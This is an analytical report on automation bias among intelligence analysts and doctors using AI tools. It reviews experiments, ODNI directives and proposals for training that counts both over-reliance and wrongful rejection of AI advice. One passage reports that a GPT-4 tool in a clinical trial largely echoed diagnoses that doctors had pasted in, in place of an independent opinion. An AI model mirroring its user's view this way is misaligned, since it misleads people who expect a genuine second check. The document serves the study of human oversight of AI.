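Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Ten faults occurred while they practised with the aid. It worked perfectly for half the students, while for the others it missed two of the faults, and the experimenters made sure they noticed. The experimenters warned both groups that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system.

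In the test that followed, the aid handled eleven faults correctly, missed two and gave a false diagnosis of the last one.

| Failure in the test | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| Second missed alarm | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked the fault |
| False diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

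The warning alone did little to stop the students from overlooking the first fault, but they seem to have learned from that one real failure to watch for the second. The groups were tiny (18 per cent is two students out of eleven), but the difference at the first missed alarm is too large to attribute to chance.

Seeing missed alarms did not protect students from the false diagnosis. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had tested the opposite case, in which trainees met false diagnoses during practice. They reported that those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning, but did not look at the system more often when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn which part of a machine fails and go on trusting the rest. An analyst who has caught a tool mistranslating names may check its translations carefully but never check whether it left cables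 out of her queue. Her training would have to include both wrong output and omissions.

A larger experiment with the same simulation found that receiving a false diagnosis does reduce later commission errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested 88 students and told them all always to cross-check. Half received a false diagnosis at the start of their working session, and everyone received one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final false diagnosis (20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had (5 per cent).

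The early failure affected behaviour for longer than it affected trust, though nobody tested the students again weeks later. In the groups that worked for two hours, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses before they trusted the aid as much as they had before the failure. Even then, they looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for students who had seen no failure, without taking measurably longer.

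More checking would have prevented only some of the errors. Of the eleven students who followed the final false diagnosis, six had left some of the relevant readings unchecked. Four had looked at all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these four said a gas flow was normal when it was much too low. One knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. An analyst could likewise open the source document behind a chatbot's claim and fail to take in what it says. Writing down what the document says before comparing it with the claim might help, though this experiment did not test that.

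Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Reichenbach and colleagues' result is consistent with this if "prevented" means "eliminated", because two students still followed the false diagnosis. Even so, a fall from nine errors to two would be useful.

Neither experiment reported how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. There is some reason to worry, because Dietvorst's participants often abandoned a more accurate model after seeing it err, but they had no way to check its forecasts. The spacecraft students could check the aid's advice against reliable readings, so they had less need to reject it on suspicion. Their vigilance took more effort, though. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen missed alarms made about 19 requests for information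 a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others.

### Making people answer for their decisions

People who expect to justify a decision may take more care over it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made people answerable for their accuracy, and Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites their study as evidence that such accountability can improve performance.

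Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable. Doing so had no significant effect. The pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable did perform better, but that may be because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Many pilots probably already feel responsible when they fly, so imposing accountability would add little. The same could be true of analysts.

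These experiments measured only over-reliance, so they don't show whether accountable people also reject more good advice. That probably depends on what they have to answer for. An analyst who expects blame only for following the machine when it is wrong has a reason to overrule it whenever she is unsure, while one who expects blame only for overruling it has a reason to go along with it. Making analysts answer for accuracy whether they follow the machine or overrule it should not push them either way.

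Reminding people of their responsibility also gives them no information about the machine. In the experiment with an AI hiring tool, telling people about the system's errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

AI-literacy courses try to give people that information in a general form. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of how far doctors defer to a language model, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors,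 the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

| | All recommendations correct | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the loss in the reasoning score was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval, 8 to 20). These averages include three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group must have averaged about 62 per cent on the three cases with errors, because 62 and 85 average to about 73. The errors would have lowered their scores by about 23 points on each affected case. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the loss was probably larger among those who read a wrong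 recommendation.

Some of this loss may come from the lack of good advice rather than from automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, which presumably helped them. A doctor who spotted an error and ignored it lacked that help, so she would have scored lower than the comparison group even though the error hadn't misled her. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

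The trial also cannot show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained doctors' scores might have fallen further. It does show that doctors' scores can still drop sharply after 20 hours of instruction that included practice in critical evaluation. The scores do not measure how often doctors rejected correct recommendations, so the trial could not have detected whether the course made them too suspicious.

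*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring both errors. The researchers gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The ranking became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26, while accuracy stayed the same for the other 94. Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They knew that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. This study also had no comparison group without the lecture.

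### Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer

Hayden's students recorded their own ranking first, which could also protect people from the machine's errors. An analyst who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the tool's, while one who sees the tool's label first may look only for features that fit it.

Recent evidence supports this explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI about an August 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to family doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held up even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. But people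 who saw the AI's answer before forming their own, including doctors, deferred to it more.

Deferring more to an AI is harmful only when the AI is wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found no overall advantage for doctors who gave their own analysis before seeing the AI's. Seventy doctors in the United States worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some gave their analysis first, and the others saw the AI's first. In both groups, the system then compared the two analyses and commented on the disagreements.

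| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Chance could explain the three-point difference between the two groups of doctors. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The AI was much better at these cases than doctors working without it, so a procedure that encouraged doctors to keep their own answers could have lowered their scores by making them reject good advice. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same procedure might have raised their scores.

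Everett and colleagues did not report how often doctors followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. The closest figures are for the doctors who judged the case before using the AI. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they used it.

The procedure also had a flaw that an intelligence agency could easily repeat. Doctors who made their own judgement first then pasted their answers into the AI before it gave its own. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had pasted them in and 3 per cent when the doctor had not. The AI was probably partly repeating the doctor's opinion rather than giving a second one. An analyst who wants an independent check should record her judgement where the tool can't read it.

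### Prompts that force a check

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested judging first alongside two other ways of making people think. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, meaning features that interrupt quick decisions and prompt people to think.

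The table covers the first part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for meals where the advice was right, but their other figures allow a rough estimate.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 72% | 67% | 40% |
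| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

In a hundred meals, the forcing designs produced about five more correct answers on the 25 where the AI was wrong and about four fewer on the 75 where it was right. The fall in accuracy when the AI was right, from 72 to 67 per cent, could be due to chance, and some participants in the design with a button may have missed good advice because they never clicked. But a loss of about this size would explain why a large drop in over-reliance barely raised overall accuracy.

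The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over waiting. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that busy analysts would look for ways around them. The designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A more recent approach is to show people which answers deserve a closer look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families.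 Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The score covered all six cases, so if the cues led doctors to reject some good advice, the doctors lost less from that than the cues gained them elsewhere. The score does not show whether doctors became less likely both to accept bad advice and to reject good advice. The cues may also work less well outside a trial. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they are less likely to notice one they would have made themselves, and might give it a green light.

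### Why a general warning can trade one error for the other

An analyst who is warned that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know which answers are wrong. If she can check answers against something reliable, as the spacecraft students could, the warning may lead her to check more and reduce both kinds of error. Otherwise, she can respond only by accepting fewer answers, both good and bad.

The invented analyst from the earlier example disagrees with a tool on 360 of 1,000 images. The tool is right on 255 of these and she is right on 105, but she can't tell which are which. She accepts the tool's answer in 80 per cent of the disagreements before a warning and 60 per cent after it. The last row shows what happens if she instead learns that the tool does badly on hazy images, assuming that 100 of the disagreements concern hazy images and that the tool is right on only 25 of those.

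| | Wrong advice followed (of 105) | Right advice rejected (of 255) | Images right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 84 | 51 | 820 |
| After a general warning | 63 | 102 | 790 |
| Overrules the tool on hazy images only | 30 | 25 | 900 |

The warning prevents 21 errors of following wrong advice but causes 51 errors of rejecting right advice. An agency might still want that result if following wrong advice did more than about 2.4 times (51/21) as much damage as rejecting right advice. But someone who measured only how often people followed wrong advice would call the training a success, no matter how much right advice it led them to reject.

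Knowing when the tool fails reduces both over-trust and the rejection of good advice, because it gives the analyst a reason to trust some answers more than others. The obvious way to teach this is to tell her after each case whether the tool was right, whether she was right and what kind of case it was. This feedback has to include the tool's successes, because seeing only memorable failures could make her distrust the tool in general, as a warning can.

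The evidence for this is indirect. Trainees in the spacecraft simulation became more vigilant about the particular function they had seen fail, which suggests that people can learn selectively from failures. The traffic lights in Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial also distinguished good answers from bad ones, but they appeared before the doctors decided and didn't teach the doctors to tell the difference themselves. A direct test would give one group feedback on every case and another the same practice without feedback, then count how often each group accepted bad advice and rejected good advice on new cases.

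Feedback would do little good if people could not recognise a pattern in the tool's errors. What they learn could also go out of date, because a new version of a language model may fail on different questions.

### An exercise that counts both errors

An agency could build such a test from old cases whose answers it now knows. Each trainee might answer 80 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a missile launcher. An AI tool would give correct advice on 60 of them and wrong advice on 20. The trainee would record her answer and her confidence, see the tool's advice and then give a final answer. The tool should not receive her first answer.

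The wrong advice should come from the tool's own past mistakes where possible, because errors that a trainer invents may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Trainers would probably have to include more mistakes than the tool normally makes to have enough to score. Afterwards, they should tell trainees how often the tool fails in ordinary use, or trainees may end up trusting it too little.

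A second task would test for omission errors, which questions with visible advice can't reveal. The trainee would have an hour to work through a queue of reports ranked by a triage tool, with five important reports among the 40 at the bottom. Without the time limit, she could ignore even the tool's correct rankings without lowering her score, because she could read every report.

The table gives invented scores for two trainees whose first answers were right on 56 of the 80 questions. It counts only disagreements as evidence of reliance on the tool.

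| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the tool's wrong answer (of 14 chances) | 9 | 3 |
| Kept her own wrong answer when the tool was right (of 18 chances) | 3 | 11 |
| Important low-ranked reports left unread (of 5) | 4 | 1 |
| Unimportant low-ranked reports read (of 35) | 3 | 30 |
| Final answers right (of 80) | 62 | 60 |

Their final scores are nearly the same, and neither is much better than the 60 they would have got by always following the tool. But they need different training. Trainee A accepts too many of the tool's answers and should practise finding its mistakes. Trainee B rejects too many and should see how often the tool was right when she overruled it. A lecture on the dangers of AI might help A but would probably make B worse, much as the calibration course made underconfident analysts more underconfident.

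Trainers could find out why B rejects so much by replacing the tool's advice on some questions with real answers from a colleague with a similar record. If she rejects the colleague's correct answers just as often, she discounts advice in general, and teaching her about AI is unlikely to change that. Her confidence ratings would show whether she is also too sure of her own answers.

Recording a first answer may make trainees more careful than they are at work, where the tool's answer often comes first. To check this, the exercise could show the tool's answer first on a random third of the questions and compare the share of final answers that were right with the share on the other questions. It could not score that third for reliance, because without a first answer nobody can tell whether the trainee changed her mind.

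After the first set of questions, the agency could randomly give some trainees a general warning, others detailed feedback and the rest nothing. All would then answer a new set, and another some months later to see whether any benefit had lasted. One trainee's results would be too uncertain to judge the training by, because someone who follows wrong advice half the time still has about a 9 per cent chance of following it four times or fewer in 14. The agency should use individual scores to guide coaching and pool the scores of many trainees to decide which training works.

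## What intelligence agencies require and what analysts propose

US intelligence agencies must train their analysts in professional standards and in AI, but their two main directives do not require a test that counts both how often analysts rely too much on AI and how often they reject its good advice. Most of the rules, and most of the changes analysts have proposed, guard against trusting AI too much. Meanwhile, the CIA plans to build AI into all its analytic software.

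### How far AI has entered the work

The CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, possibly for the first time, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expects "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. Semafor doesn't say what the report was about or whether anyone checked it before release. If nobody did, its readers were the first people who could have caught a mistake, and they had less information to check it against than an analyst would have had.

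The CIA has also spoken of "teams of AI agents". Developments Today's *The CIA is describing a future of hybrid human-AI intelligence work* suggests that analysts may come to spend as much time directing software as writing. An analyst who supervises several agents at once will have less time to check each one.

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) notes that the CIA's open-source unit built an internal ChatGPT-style tool and that the FBI uses AI to help decide which tips to handle first. A tip that the software ranks too low can lead to an omission error.

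Some readers of intelligence may soon bypass analysts. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes platforms, including one called OSIRIS, that are beginning to let policymakers explore intelligence themselves instead of waiting for a finished report. US analytic standards govern "analytic products", and a chatbot's reply to an official may not count as one.

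DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. This is reasonable, since refusing a tool that outperforms analysts also means missing correct answers. But an agency can correct its course only if it finds its mistakes. It will probably learn of a chatbot's false claim if an operation goes wrong, but it may not notice a correct answer in its logs that an analyst dismissed.

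### Standards that apply to every analyst

ODNI's analytic standards, Directive 203, do not mention AI, but several of their rules are relevant to it. Analysts must use techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and must watch for the influence of existing judgements. A chatbot's answer can influence an analyst in the same way as a colleague's earlier report. Analysts must also consider contrary information and tell readers about significant differences in judgement. An analyst who rejects a tool's answer arguably has such a difference to report. However, the directive's example is a disagreement between two agencies, and the directive does not tell analysts to report a disagreement with a machine.

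The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. This should discourage them from leaving out a tool's surprising but well-supported warning for fear of being blamed if it proves wrong.

A December 2022 law introduced a requirement for annual training in these standards (CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code), and the directive now makes agency heads responsible for meeting it. The DoD Inspector General (2023) found that several military intelligence organisations, including the Office of Naval Intelligence and Cyber Command, had not trained new analysts in the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic.

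Cyber Command also had no programme for reviewing the quality of its reports. The Defense Department did not formally require combatant commands, its main operational headquarters, to have boards that do these reviews. Special Operations Command, where the false report about the Chinese ship began, is a combatant command, so unless the policy had changed by 2026, the department did not formally require it to have a board either.

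### What the AI directive requires

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, makes intelligence staff responsible for any analysis or decision that draws on AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each tool they use. They must be able to review and challenge its findings, and to reject or replace them "when appropriate".

The power to reject a finding protects only against over-reliance. The directive's policy section does not require an analyst to record a rejection or give a reason for it. It also does not settle who is responsible for a report that AI wrote without human involvement, which could be the official who ordered it, the person who released it or the team that built the system.

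Before using a tool, an agency must confirm that it suits the task. The agency must then keep testing the tool for unexpected changes in performance and audit it periodically. These tests could produce a record of how often the tool is right on a particular kind of question, which analysts usually lack. Staff must be able to review the audit results, but agencies do not have to show an analyst the tool's record while she is deciding whether to believe the tool. Doctors in Qazi and colleagues' 2026 trial did better when they had such information.

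ODNI also requires a central registry of the agencies' AI models. Depending on what the entries contain, an analyst could use it to check whether another agency's chatbot runs on the same model as her own. If it does, agreement between the two chatbots is weak evidence that their answer is correct.

The directive requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods, which could exempt much intelligence work. Most of the directive, including the notice requirement, also does not apply to free public AI, such as a chatbot, that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The agencies' general framework for managing AI risks still applies when an analyst consults such a chatbot.

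The directive requires agencies to ensure that their staff have the basic AI skills their jobs need, and more advanced ones where appropriate, but it leaves those skills to be defined later. An agency could therefore teach analysts to write good prompts without having them practise spotting wrong answers from the AI.

Directive 505 often mentions bias, but it mainly addresses unintended bias in AI systems, including unlawful discrimination. For bias in analysis, it refers to Directive 203, which does not mention AI, so neither directive directly covers automation bias.

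### Citing a chatbot

The agencies have more detailed disclosure rules for open sources. A separate ODNI directive already required sourcing information in almost every analytic product it covers. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, including material from generative AI, as Federal News Network reported. Analysts must describe each source and say whether it is credible, and agencies should limit how much unevaluated open-source material they share. The standard applies both to analysis that combines all types of intelligence and to reports based only on open sources.

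Pangea Research notes that ODNI's broader directives on analysis and sourcing do not specify how analysts should document their use of an AI tool. Babel Street, which sells software for open-source research, gives an example citation under the new standard that includes the prompt. This lets a reviewer see whether the analyst asked a leading question, but the reviewer may not be able to reproduce the answer, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

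Telling readers that AI was involved may not make them rely on it more appropriately. In earlier experiments, labelling advice as AI-generated made some people more likely to follow it and made little difference to others. None of these experiments tested a label on an intelligence report, so an agency cannot assume that a watermark will make officers more careful. It might make them dismiss sound reports.

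Disclosure also does little about omission errors, because analysts cannot cite a cable they never read. McMahon points out that analysts may not know when AI helped produce the findings they build on, because it now commonly sorts and retrieves data.

### What governments agreed about training

One international text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, mentions automation bias by name. The US State Department published a first version in February 2023 and described its guidelines as not legally binding, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept offers best practices for international military use of AI*. Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023.

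Governments that endorsed the declaration agreed to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration does not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Training that covered capabilities properly could still help officers recognise good advice, but a government could also claim to be following the clause if its training only made officers more suspicious. Such training would be wrong for people like the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, who already tended to reject a targeting system's advice.

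The declaration covers AI tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm", so it can apply to a military analyst's chatbot as well as to a weapon. It calls for military AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within them. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because one analyst may ask it to translate a message and another may ask it to judge whether a cargo is nuclear. Good performance on the first task is little evidence that it will do well on the second.

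| | Directive 203 | Directive 505, policy section | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Annual, in the analytic standards | AI skills suited to each job | A system's capabilities and limitations |
| Checking | Weigh sources, alternatives and contrary information | Test and audit tools; staff can reject output | Test systems within their defined uses |
| Disclosure | Describe sources and methods | Tell recipients about AI's role, with exceptions | Make systems transparent to defence staff |
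| Names automation bias | No | No | Yes |
| Names unwarranted rejection of AI output | No | No | No |

### Rewriting the analytic standards

McMahon, a senior analyst in the US government, proposed adding wording on AI to Directive 203. It would require analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and to explain their reasoning, their evidence and their confidence.

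This wording is meant to prevent over-reliance, but taken literally it would cause under-reliance. In the invented example of 1,000 images, an analyst who always relied on herself did much worse than the tool alone. McMahon presumably does not want analysts to ignore their tools, since he also allows AI to "inform" their judgements. He may mean that an analyst should form her own view, compare it with the tool's output and be able to defend whichever she adopts. The evidence for forming a view before seeing the AI's output is mixed. People who did so in the skin-diagnosis experiment deferred less to the AI, but Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage.

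McMahon also wants tools to separate a document's contents from the AI's inferences. He imagines a surveillance team following a suspected spy who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. A tool should list those actions rather than simply report that the suspect drove "evasively". It should then suggest that he may have been trying to detect or lose his followers, and cite a source for that interpretation. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. A chatbot built this way would have listed the goods on the Chinese ship's manifest separately from its claim that they were weapons parts.

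Such a design could reduce both errors, because an analyst who can easily check an answer may discover that it is wrong, or that a surprising answer is right. She would still have to take in what the sources say, which some students in the spacecraft simulation failed to do.

McMahon's other proposals include AI-literacy training for all intelligence staff, a permanent group to study how AI affects analytic standards, and a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine a failure before it happens and work out what could cause it. In the pre-mortem, one committee would write scenarios in which analysts use AI during a crisis, and another would look for ways this could lead to an intelligence failure. McMahon describes the danger as a flawed tool or flawed use of one. He does not ask the second committee to consider an analyst who ignores a correct warning, though it could. He cites articles from business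 publications to support the pre-mortem method, not a trial with intelligence analysts.

### Teaching analysts what an output represents

*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) sets out three principles for training analysts in AI. Ellison is a researcher at a British university, and the essay is not peer reviewed. He argues that analysts need to understand what the outputs of AI tools represent, but do not need to know how to build or run the tools.

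His first principle is to distinguish AI-facilitated outputs, which analysts could produce themselves more slowly, from AI-generated outputs, many of which analysts could not produce themselves. For example, when software sorts 10,000 shipping records by port, the output is AI-facilitated, and an analyst can check it by sorting a few records herself.

AI-generated outputs come from statistical patterns. In supervised learning, a program might study ships with known cargoes, find the formula that best reproduces those answers and apply it to new ships. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for hidden structure without known answers, such as a group of ships that behave alike. An analyst can't check that group by repeating the work by hand. A chatbot's summary is harder to classify because an analyst could have written one herself, but the model produces it from statistical patterns and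 may include information that isn't in any source.

Ellison's second principle distinguishes statistical estimates from predictions based on how something works. Suppose a tool estimates the chance of an invasion from troop build-ups that preceded earlier invasions. The tool is interpolating if the new build-up is within the range of past cases, but if the build-up is larger than any of them, it is extrapolating and less evidence supports its estimate. An analyst who reasons that the army cannot move until its fuel arrives makes what Ellison calls a mechanistic prediction, which can apply to a case with no precedent if she is right about the fuel.

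The third principle covers what an output depends on and what limits its usefulness, including whether anyone can reproduce it. Ellison notes that many intelligence questions concern events so unusual that there may be too little data to justify using AI.

These principles could reduce both errors because they give analysts reasons to trust some outputs more than others. There was little sign that general knowledge of AI protected people in the aircraft experiments or the trial with doctors in Pakistan, but neither tested Ellison's more specific principles. Researchers could teach the principles to half of a group of analysts, then count how often each half accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. Ellison expects training to need continual revision as the tools and the people using them change, so one successful trial would not be conclusive for long.

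### Labels, rival models and audits

Five more measures proposed for US intelligence in June 2026 concern generative AI. For each, the table lists the error it mainly addresses and the closest evidence from other settings.

| Measure | Error it mainly addresses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI's contribution and describe the prompts | Over-reliance | Labelling advice as AI has had inconsistent effects |
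| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and analysis of alternatives | Both, if people also challenge the analyst's own view | Volunteers trained to question assumptions made better forecasts |
| Combine several AI models with human judgement | Both | Small teams of AI systems forecast better than the best single system |
| Teach analysts about AI's false output, bias and overconfidence | Over-reliance | Doctors with AI training still did worse when advice was wrong |
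| Keep logs and review mistakes that AI led to | Over-reliance | None of the training trials tested this |

Of these proposals, combining several models has the clearest mathematical support. Suppose three tools each answer 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make unrelated errors. The majority answer will be right 94 per cent of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15). But if two of the three are copies of the same model, their shared answer will always be the majority answer, which will be right only 85 per cent of the time.

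The analyst can also cast the deciding vote between two independent tools, even if she is less accurate than either. If each tool is right 85 per cent of the time, then over 1,000 questions they will agree on the right answer about 722 times and disagree 255 times. If she is right on 70 per cent of their disagreements, the number of correct answers rises to about 901, against 850 for one tool alone. She cannot overrule the tools when they agree, which protects their correct answers but also prevents her from correcting a mistake they share.

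The proposed reviews would examine cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. An agency that studied only those cases would find only reasons to trust AI less, so it should also review cases in which analysts overruled the tool. If analysts overrule 5 per cent of its outputs, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten overrulings. Reviewers would learn more from 100 accepted outputs and 100 overruled ones, if they corrected for the unequal sampling when calculating overall error rates. They would also need to read some of the reports that nobody opened because a triage tool had ranked them too low.

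### Speed and delegation

Better checks will achieve little if analysts have no time to use them. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and easily readable results, which can make it harder to sustain deeper understanding and restraint. He wants analysts to make an explicit "posture choice". An analyst might, for example, decide before opening a chatbot whether a question needs a quick answer or slower work.

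Edmondson's argument is mainly relevant to over-reliance. It fits Cao and colleagues' finding that people with less time stayed closer to an AI's suggestion, although that experiment did not ask anyone to choose a posture. He also says that the pressures rarely cause an immediate error. If so, an experiment lasting an hour or two could miss the damage, and an agency would have to follow its analysts for months to detect it.

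In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence itself as a form of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or personally inspect an enemy's missiles, so she relies on intelligence officers to gather the information and interpret it. An analyst who uses AI in turn delegates part of that work to it.

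Analysts can trust an AI tool too much or too little, much as a manager can delegate badly by never checking an assistant's work or by redoing all of it. But a manager learns how far to trust an assistant by seeing how the work turns out. Many analysts will not get that feedback about an AI tool unless their agency records its answers and later finds out which were right.
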